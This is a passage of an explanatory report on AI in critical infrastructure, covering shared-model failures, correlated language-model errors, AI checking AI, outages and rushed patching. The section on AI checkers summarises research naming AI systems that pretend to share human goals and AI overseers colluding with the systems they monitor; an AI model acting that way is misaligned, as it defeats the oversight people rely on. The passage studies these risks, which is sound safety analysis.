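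Of the systems used in these five sectors, trading algorithms can do the most damage in an hour. In 2012, faulty conventional software cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. US rules require brokers to have automatic checks that reject orders above preset limits, and EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These controls work the same way whether the orders come from a simple program or a learned model. If one firm's algorithm stops, other firms can usually keep trading, but that firm may be left with positions it cannot manage quickly.

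Banks have been more cautious with language models. JPMorgan Chase has given about 200,000 employees an in-house assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarising. The assistant does not move money, but its mistakes can influence employees who do.

### What keeps AI out of control roles

Safety certification is one of a few obstacles shared by the sectors where AI mostly advises. Developers of aircraft software normally have to trace each part of the code to a written requirement and test it, which is hard when a model has learned its behaviour from data. The International Society of Automation (2025) proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems, treating generative AI separately from classical machine learning. The proposal is not a rule, but it could guide regulators.

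Old equipment is another obstacle. Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure operators must keep services running continuously, connect new software to legacy systems, and fit tests into short windows. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has called his agency's facilities "grossly archaic", according to FedScoop. An AI planner can advise staff in such a facility long before anyone could safely connect it to the controls.

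Liability also favours using AI to advise rather than decide, because a licensed operator or doctor who makes the final decision can be held responsible for it. Assigning responsibility is harder when nobody can explain the AI's part in the decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. It also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. The makers of LumineticsCore instead accepted liability for its diagnoses, which removed one reason for doctors to insist on checking them.

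These obstacles slow AI's direct control of infrastructure more than they slow its embedding in the organisations that run it. Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure organisations are adopting language models and agents faster than they are developing ways to assure their safety. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI has already cited their "growing dependency" as a risk.

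| Sector | System | Role | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Demand and solar forecasts | Advisory, though they can feed automatic dispatch | Control-room operators |
| Power | Battery trading software | Control | Battery owner |
| Nuclear | Document search | Indirect | Plant staff |
| Nuclear | Fuel prediction | Advisory | Fuel engineers |
| Water | Sewer blockage alerts | Advisory | Water company staff |
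| Water | Aeration software | Advisory, or control within limits | Plant operators |
| Transport | SMART | Advisory | FAA specialists and local managers |
| Transport | Robotaxis | Control | The company, by withdrawing the cars |
| Health | Stroke and sepsis alerts | Advisory | Doctors and nurses |
| Health | Retinal screening | Control, since it issues the result | Eye specialist, after referral |
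| Health | Note-writing software | Indirect | The doctor who signs the note |
| Finance | Card-fraud models | Control | Bank staff, usually after a complaint |
| Finance | Automated lending | Control | Lender's staff, on review |
| Finance | Trading algorithms | Control | Traders and automatic limits |

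## Shared models and simultaneous errors

Separate organisations can fail together if they use the same AI model, different models that learned from the same data, or the same supplier. Two grid companies with no staff, equipment or owner in common may still make the same mistake on the same day because both followed advice from the same model.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers had to deal with common-cause failures long before AI. Two backup pumps in a nuclear plant, for example, can fail together because they share a design flaw or stand in the same flooded room. In the 1970s, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to account for this, the beta-factor model. It splits each unit's chance of failure, *p*, into two parts. A fraction β of failures strikes all the units at once, and the rest happen independently:

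chance that all units fail together = β × *p*

chance that a given unit fails on its own = (1 − β) × *p*

Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance of failure in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance of all 100 failing in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰. If β is 10%, the chance is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The expected number of failures is still about one a year, with 0.9 coming from operators that fail on their own and 0.1 from the 0.1% chance that all 100 fail together.

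| β | Expected failures a year | Yearly chance that all 100 fail together | Years with no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Practically zero | 37% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5% | 60% |

As β rises, years without a failure become more common, so a good record is weak evidence that the danger is low. With β at 10%, the operators have a 99% chance of going ten years without a simultaneous failure. A regulator who looked only at those ten years would see about nine isolated failures and could easily conclude that the operators were independent.

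A hundred failures at once also tend to do more harm than the same hundred spread over a century. An operator that fails alone can borrow crews and equipment from its neighbours, but a hundred operators that fail together have to wait for the same vendor's engineers. Insurers worry about shared AI because the claims would all arrive together.

The model is deliberately crude. In practice, a shared flaw usually affects only some users, because their settings and the data they feed the system differ. More detailed versions of the model give separate probabilities for two, three or more units failing together. The 10% is also only an assumption, because engineers normally estimate β from records of past equipment failures, and AI in infrastructure has no comparable record.

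### Different suppliers, same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers might reduce β. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a version of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. The approach depended on the programs failing on different inputs.

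Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

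The students worked separately, but their programs failed on some of the same inputs because parts of the problem were harder than others and different people made mistakes in the same places. The effect may be larger or smaller in industry, since these were students solving a small problem. The failures overlapped only in part, so a vote among several programs could still do better than a typical single program.

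Software buyers can create the same overlap more directly by all choosing one product, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a common algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the list, and any mistake in the list affects both firms. The second firm's own judgement would have added new information.

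At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better using the algorithm regardless of what the other firm does, yet the two hires are worse overall than if neither firm had used it. This result concerns hiring and involves no sudden breakdown, but the same incentive applies to infrastructure. A grid company choosing the best assistant for itself has little reason to consider the harm it adds by using the same one as everyone else.

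### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share errors even though each company builds its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this in three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards on which 349 and 71 models had answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong. In the third dataset, 20 models rated résumés, and the paper checked whether their ratings were too high or too low in the same cases.

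On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only 33% of the time. Two models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Using both of those models would have given a buyer almost no variety in wrong answers, even though they came from different companies.

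More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are common to all the models. In the beta-factor model, *p* falls while β rises, so the chance of a simultaneous failure, β × *p*, could rise or fall.

Part of the agreement may come from the tests themselves. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will be marked as making the same error, and the best models will be marked this way most often. Questions with one very tempting wrong option would also lead people to choose the same wrong answer. Neither explanation easily accounts for the agreement in the résumé ratings, which had no options to choose from.

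*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. It tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, every model answered incorrectly. Each of those 160 questions had nine wrong options, and if the models had picked among them at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. The actual share varied by question and was spread evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of around 61%. On some questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

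*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the most recent replication, tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known in advance which one.

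Weaker voters alone are unlikely to explain this result, although they can also make a vote do worse than the best model. If fifteen models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

In all of these experiments, every model received the same written questions or documents. Control rooms rarely face identical situations, so errors there should coincide less often. They would be most likely to coincide during an event that puts every operator in the same unusual position at once, such as a regional storm, which is also when a shared mistake would do the most harm.

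### Using one AI to check another

An AI checker can examine every decision, which human reviewers do not have the capacity to do. But it may have learned the same errors as the system it checks. If both models have learned that a certain breaker code means "live" when it means "under maintenance", the checker will approve the wrong switching operation with full confidence.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the first system's errors rest on misconceptions that the checker shares, so that it always misses them, and that it misses a fraction *m* of the others:

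errors that slip through = all errors × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

The earlier example of human review had 1,000 harmful decisions a day. Here is what happens to them if each AI checker misses 10% of the errors it can see, and a second checker has the same blind spots as the first but is otherwise independent.

| Errors the checkers cannot see (*s*) | Missed with one checker | Missed with two |
|---|---|---|
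| 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 190 | 109 |
| 30% | 370 | 307 |

If the checkers share no blind spots, the second removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. When *s* is 30%, it removes only about a sixth, and no number of similar checkers could bring the remaining errors below 300. One flawed AI checker would still miss far fewer harmful decisions than the reviewers in the earlier example, who sampled at random and missed 982. The danger is assuming that a second or third checker multiplies the protection.

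Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about safety measures in general. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated, because the other nine then add no protection beyond the first.

They then examined seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, systems that pretend to share human goals, and systems that collude with each other. Three methods that fit easily into the way companies train models today are vulnerable to nearly the same conditions. For example, having one AI rate another's output during training and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model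 are both vulnerable to the same six. One of the six is collusion, a problem specific to arrangements in which one AI is supposed to oversee another.

Some combinations look much better. One method has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another directly adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, these methods share only one clear weakness, which is that a model may behave well in training and badly in new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the other methods do.

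The analysis is explicitly exploratory. Each entry in the table is a judgement of yes, no or unclear, with no probabilities, and the table covers training and design rather than checkers that monitor a system in operation. The table also contradicts the text in at least one place. It marks a method called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says the method may be prone to both. The arithmetic of the ten safeguards doesn't depend on the table.

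For an infrastructure operator, the best check on an AI may be something other than a language model, such as a conventional physics calculation or a safety relay. These checks are not trained on internet data, and even narrow ones can be valuable because they are unlikely to fail at the same time as the model.

### When the supplier fails

A shared model can also go offline. An outage is easier to notice than a wrong answer, but it affects every customer at once, whatever they are using the model for.

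ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages of one service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. Claude began returning errors at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time and recovered by 9:16. Grok was down for about three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 7:43 to 8:17, followed by a second spell of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

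The failures spread to services built on the models. Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS case, uses models from several providers, which should protect it when one of them fails. But that morning it blamed problems at both Grok and Claude for its own disruption, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The figure in the title comes from Downdetector, which collects user complaints, and gives at best a rough idea of the scale. During a smaller fault on 1 December, users named ChatGPT in more than 80% of the problem reports on Downdetector, although the fault was in a dashboard for usage statistics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*

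Nobody has established whether the three September outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, traced its outage to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a SpaceXAI customer. Earlier in the year, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis with more than 220,000 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Grok and Claude also failed at almost the same time. But Anthropic attributed its outage only to an "infrastructure issue", and it also runs its models on other companies' computers.

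A link between the Grok and Claude outages is therefore plausible, but a link to ChatGPT's is less so, because OpenAI's trouble started about an hour later and the company gave a separate explanation. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services had no outages that day, which rules out the most obvious shared suppliers. It also mentions some users' theory that people who lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. No evidence supports this for 3 September, but this kind of overload is a real risk. If three suppliers each carry a third of the traffic and one fails, each of the other two must handle 50% more traffic.

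The Colossus lease shows how hard it is for a customer to know whether its suppliers are independent. A hospital that kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have had contracts with two rival companies but could still have depended on one site in Memphis. An analyst quoted by ITPro recommends using several models and mapping the infrastructure beneath them, but the mapping is difficult when suppliers don't explain their failures in detail.

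Redundancy inside a single supplier can be just as misleading. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an earlier outage in which a single maintenance job disabled both of a database's read replicas, the copies that handle requests for information. The replicas were meant to cover for each other. The main database was intact, but the service that checks the identity of users and other programs across all of OpenAI's products relied on the replicas. A large portion of requests failed for three and a half hours, with a peak of 75% on ChatGPT. The *Postmortem Library* kept by ilert, a company that sells incident software, summarises a later OpenAI failure of much the same kind, in which one replica went down and the remaining capacity could not carry the load.

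Customers also depend on their supplier's own suppliers. OpenAI (2025) reports that a faulty configuration at an outside networking company blocked its websites for about three hours on 18 November 2025. The mobile apps and the interface through which other companies' software uses the models kept working, so customers' access depended on how they connected.

Such faults are frequent. *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's programming interface, ChatGPT and Codex all had trouble at once on 25 July 2026, in the company's fourth incident in four days. On 1 December, Codex users had trouble starting and resuming tasks while most of OpenAI's hosted code reviews and security reviews for private projects were also returning errors. A company that used OpenAI both to write its code and to check it could have lost both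 at once. Its developers could wait a few hours for the reviews to come back, but if they were in a hurry and released the code unreviewed, the outage would have removed a safeguard.

### The case for a shared model

The strongest reason to share a model is that a hundred operators can together test one product far more thoroughly than each could test its own. They also find faults faster. If the first company to find a flaw reports it, the vendor can repair it before it affects the other 99. Railway's fix after the PocketOS deletion, for example, protected all its customers from the mistake that one of them had suffered, whereas companies that had each built their own system would have had to find and fix the problem separately.

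The beta-factor model gives a way to compare the two. Suppose that better testing cuts each operator's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, but that half of the remaining failures now strike everyone at once. The expected number of failures falls from one a year to 0.2. Half of those 0.2 are isolated, and the other half come from a 0.1% yearly chance that all 100 operators fail together. If a failure costs an operator *k* times as much when everyone else is down as well, the comparison is:

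separate systems: 1

shared system: 0.1 + 0.1 × *k*

The shared system does less harm overall unless *k* is greater than nine. In the earlier example of the grid assistant, companies that could still switch by hand lost power for an hour whether one failed or ten did, so *k* was one and sharing would be much better. Companies that could no longer work without the assistant were down for 12 hours, which makes *k* twelve and separate systems slightly better. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the better choice depends heavily on whether operators keep a fallback.

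An average also hides whether failures are spread out or simultaneous, which may matter more to a government than to an insurer. A country can absorb one failed operator a year indefinitely, but 100 failing at once might exceed its capacity to cope, even if that rarely happened.

Testing a shared model once for all operators is best at finding faults that appear in any setting. It is less likely to reveal a flaw that depends on one company's unusual equipment or on a rare event like a regional storm. A warning from the first operator to encounter a flaw helps the others only if they encounter it later. The repair also has to reach every operator through an update, which can introduce a new fault to all of them.

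Using different models also has drawbacks. The Colombian test suggests that an operator who adds weaker models for diversity may get worse answers than the best model would give alone, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best models differ least in their mistakes. For many operators, a sensible compromise would be to share a well-tested model for ordinary work and keep the checks and the fallback independent of it.

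## Software changes that disrupt many services at once

AI can raise the risk to infrastructure that it does not operate. Security researchers and attackers now use AI models to find flaws in ordinary software, and operators of banks, airports and power plants have to patch those flaws before someone exploits them. As they have to install more patches more quickly, they have less time to test each one. If many organisations install the same faulty patch in the same week, they suffer a common-cause failure, even if none of them uses AI.

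### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of a simultaneous update happened on 19 July 2024 and did not involve flaws found by AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that large organisations install on most of their Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC that day, it sent customers a small file to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. The file made the software look for 21 inputs when it had only 20. The software ran in the core of Windows, so its attempt to read the missing input crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it.

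CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

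Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes because a crashed computer would restart, load the same file and crash again, often before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes after looking up an encryption key for each one. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online.

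### More flaws to fix, and less time

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 security flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). In October 2026, it fixed about 1,400, roughly eight times the 170 or so it had fixed a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026), so the size of the increase depends heavily on the month chosen. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, so its customers do not have 20 times as many updates to install, but each update changes more code and can go wrong in more ways.

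Repairing the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed is expensive. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work on them alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

Attackers can also learn from patches, the updates that fix flaws, because comparing the old and new code reveals where the flaw was. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports a warning from Google that hackers now use AI to scan updates, work out what each one fixed and build an attack. Publishing a patch therefore puts pressure on everyone who uses the software to install it quickly.

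Several security specialists believe that testing has suffered as a result. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini much the same. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, added that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. If he is right, that person is in the same position as a grid operator who approves switching that she cannot check.

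### Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA

Five large American organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. Officials and journalists soon linked them to the rush to patch software, but the evidence for that link varies greatly from outage to outage.

| Date | Service | Operator's stated cause | Link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect in an earlier network fix | Not established |
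| 13 November | FAA network | Faulty router installation | None reported |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | Alleged |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | Not established |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |

Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it began installing over the summer. The defect overwhelmed its servers only under certain loads. An Associated Press overview on KSL dates the outage to 11 November, while Stanciuc dates it to Thursday, which was the 12th. The outage lasted about 12 hours, so both could be right in different time zones. Microsoft denies that "AI / agents" caused it, but has not explained what the fix was for. The fix could have repaired a flaw that AI had found or been unrelated to security.

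JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delays to customers' transactions. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages". The *Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed people, reported that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc notes that her publication had not verified this. The two accounts may come from the same private briefings, in which case they do not corroborate each other. The allegation fits JPMorgan's explanation, since a bad patch can introduce a software bug, but the bank has not publicly confirmed it.

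Apple has disclosed even less, attributing the disruption of the App Store, Apple Music and other services to an internal update without describing the update's purpose. Those who claim that patching caused the week's outages may be including Apple's, but they offer no evidence specific to it.

The NSA case has the strongest support. In October, after AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, security officials urged organisations to update it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance on its internal classified network. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he should know, but he spoke on the day of the outage, and the agency has published no technical account. The network does not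 connect to the public internet, so the NSA may have had more time to test the patch than a bank with a public website would.

One security executive told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in a week were unlikely to be a coincidence and suggested a shared vendor, update or dependency. Clayton told Congress that he had seen no sign of a connection. The stated causes support his view, since a router in Arkansas and a Microsoft fix from the summer have little in common. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first few, which makes clusters seem more unusual than they are. But pressure to patch quickly could make failures more frequent at many organisations without any single update linking them. Comparing the number of outages per patch before and after AI sped up the search for flaws would help show whether this is happening, but operators do not publish those figures.

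### The FAA ground stop

The air traffic failure of 13 November began when L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, replaced a telephone line as part of a switch from old copper lines to optical fibre. The work required new routers to connect the newer and older parts of the network, which carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and air traffic controllers.

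On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install one of these routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. He came back on 13 November. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the main fibre line had a fault, unknown to the technician, that kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the change through anyway. This created what Bedford called "essentially, a firestorm" of messages, which started on a backup copper line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

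A second router, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began to flood the network. L3Harris had replaced equipment there about three weeks earlier. The network was soon receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, MeriTalk reports, and the older equipment became unstable. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic had intermittent radio and radar, at times on both main and backup lines. The problem also affected several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, according to the FAA, whose account is more specific than Texas Public Radio's description of a complete shutdown.

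News reports disagree about when the FAA halted departures. The FAA says the technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* puts the halt at 3:36, while WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the instability at 3:36 and the order to halt departures at 3:54. The later time is probably right, because CBS appears to have used the time of the instability for the order. The FAA lifted the order at 8:15, so the stop lasted about four hours and 20 minutes. Reports of "nearly five hours" seem to count from the start of the technical problem.

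The FAA halted departures before it knew the cause. It knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and controllers used the remaining radio and radar to land them safely. Because almost no flights were taking off, controllers had fewer aircraft to manage after each landing. Some medical, military and police flights continued.

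L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, which stabilised the network. The FAA reported that it had disabled the broadcasting function on the two routers and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. It later paused new installations of routers of the same make.

Most of the harm fell on passengers. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, though it does not attribute them all to the ground stop. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted fewer, about 9,159, probably because it left out many smaller operators. Over three days, airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights and the disruption affected over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA had accepted a small, recoverable loss for a very large number of people to avoid the risk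 of a collision.

The companies and officials involved still disagree about the cause. Bedford blamed a "bad installation". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had configured the router in a way that sent messages in a loop, and that the router itself was sound. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, responded that the device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked the company for an update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

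These accounts are partly compatible, since a setting that is harmless on a healthy line could conflict with older equipment on a faulty one. But each party has a reason to blame another. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy also acknowledged the FAA should have supervised its contractor better, and that he asked his department's inspector general to investigate. He accused L3Harris of withholding the network's logs, which the company denies.

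The FAA has reported no AI involvement. The contractor was not repairing a security flaw either, so Clayton's general explanation of the November outages does not apply to this one. The ground stop is still relevant because it began with a routine change to old equipment, and AI-driven patching increases the number of such changes. An earlier nationwide stop, in January 2023, also began with maintenance, when contractors accidentally deleted files while synchronising a live database with its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*.

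### Staged rollout, test groups and rollback

The usual protection against a bad update is a staged rollout. Engineers first install the update on a copy of the system, then on a small test group of live machines, often about 1%. If those machines keep working for a set time, they extend the update to perhaps 10%, and then to the rest. If something goes wrong, they stop and roll back the affected machines to the earlier version.

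CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent files like the faulty one to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to a random 1% of computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The fault appeared within minutes, so engineers would have seen it before sending the file to the rest. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages.

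The test group must be large and varied enough to include machines that will fail. If a fault affects one machine in 100, a random test group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. Testing even a very large group will not reveal a fault that occurs only under conditions absent during the test. Microsoft's defect, for example, appeared only after months, when a particular load triggered it.

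Contractors had installed at least 68 of the FAA's routers without apparent trouble before El Dorado. If each installation had been an independent trial, 68 successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. The record was also weaker than it looked, because the Amarillo router had seemed to work for three weeks before it contributed to the flood.

Rollback requires a machine that can still start, so withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did nothing for most of the computers that had already crashed. If the NSA's systems failed to restart after patching, as Clayton described, its engineers would have faced a similar problem. Rollback can also fail when an update has converted stored data to a format that the old version cannot read. Where rollback is impossible, engineers may be able to isolate the faulty part or switch off a single function, as they did with the FAA's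 routers.

An operator with a main control centre and a backup can reduce the risk of losing both by updating them on different days. If both receive a faulty update at once, the backup is likely to fail for the same reason as the main centre.

### Patching late or patching badly

Each day spent testing a security patch gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw it fixes. Suppose an untested patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage that costs €2 million, and each day of testing halves that chance. A break-in would cost €10 million. The chance of a break-in is 0.1% for each day of delay if attackers are slow and 0.5% if they are fast.

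| Days of testing | Chance of an outage | Expected cost with slow attackers | Expected cost with fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| 1 | 2% | €50,000 | €90,000 |
| 2 | 1% | €40,000 | €120,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | €40,000 | €160,000 |

In an example with invented numbers, an operator facing slow attackers does best to test each patch for two or three days before installing it. If AI makes attackers five times as fast, the operator does best to install patches immediately, even though this raises the chance that each one causes an outage from 1% with two days of testing to 4%. If the number of patches also rises fivefold, the operator should expect 20 times as many outages from bad patches. Outages could therefore become much more common even if no one is careless.

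The calculation also leaves out the extra harm done when many operators fail together. As with shared models, no single operator has much reason to count it. If every operator reasons this way, they all install the same untested patch on the same day. Regulators could ask operators in a sector to patch in waves, but few would volunteer for the last wave because it would be exposed to attack for longest.

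Operators could ease the dilemma by patching some flaws sooner than others. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. An operator can install patches for the exploited flaws at once, especially on machines connected to the internet, and take the time to test the others. It can also switch off a vulnerable feature until the patch is ready. But the list of exploited flaws leaves out any whose exploitation nobody has noticed. AI could also make it easier to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore, so the share may not stay near 1.4%.

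Steinhauer expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then decline as developers repair the underlying problems. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to fix a crack. The Business Times quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works in venture capital, arguing that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and each good repair removes one permanently. But developers keep adding new code, so discoveries will decline only if developers repair flaws faster than they introduce new ones.

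## How failures cascade between systems

A faulty update can disable thousands of organisations at once. A cascade starts with a single failure, and how far it spreads depends on how the systems are connected and how much time there is to disconnect them.

### Four kinds of dependence

In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished four ways in which one infrastructure can depend on another.

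| Kind | What connects the systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One uses what the other produces | A mobile phone mast needs electricity |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other carries | A grid control room needs readings that arrive over a telecoms network |
| Geographic | Both stand in the same place | A flood reaches a substation and the telephone exchange next door |
| Logical | Human decisions, rules or markets | Commuters take their cars when the metro closes, and jam the roads |

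The geographic kind usually produces a common-cause failure, since the flood would hit the exchange even if the substation survived. The other three can produce a cascade, in which one system's failure causes another to fail.

Infrastructure systems are often interdependent. Telephone networks need power, and power companies need telephones to coordinate repairs, so a blackout that disrupts telephone service can take longer to fix. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as frequent "escalation hubs", through which a small failure can reach many other sectors.

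### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time.

Perrow attributed what he called "normal accidents" to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. By "normal" he meant unavoidable, not frequent. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when there is so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Either property alone is manageable, as in a university, which has complex interactions but plenty of slack, or an assembly line, which has little slack but simple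 interactions. When a system has both, people cannot foresee every combination of faults, and they do not have time to work out an unforeseen one as it happens.

He also thought such systems make contradictory demands on management, because complex interactions require staff who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

The main objection came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. These included US air traffic control, Navy aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. They followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency, whoever knew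 most about the problem made the decisions. If that is right, an organisation can meet both of Perrow's demands at different times.

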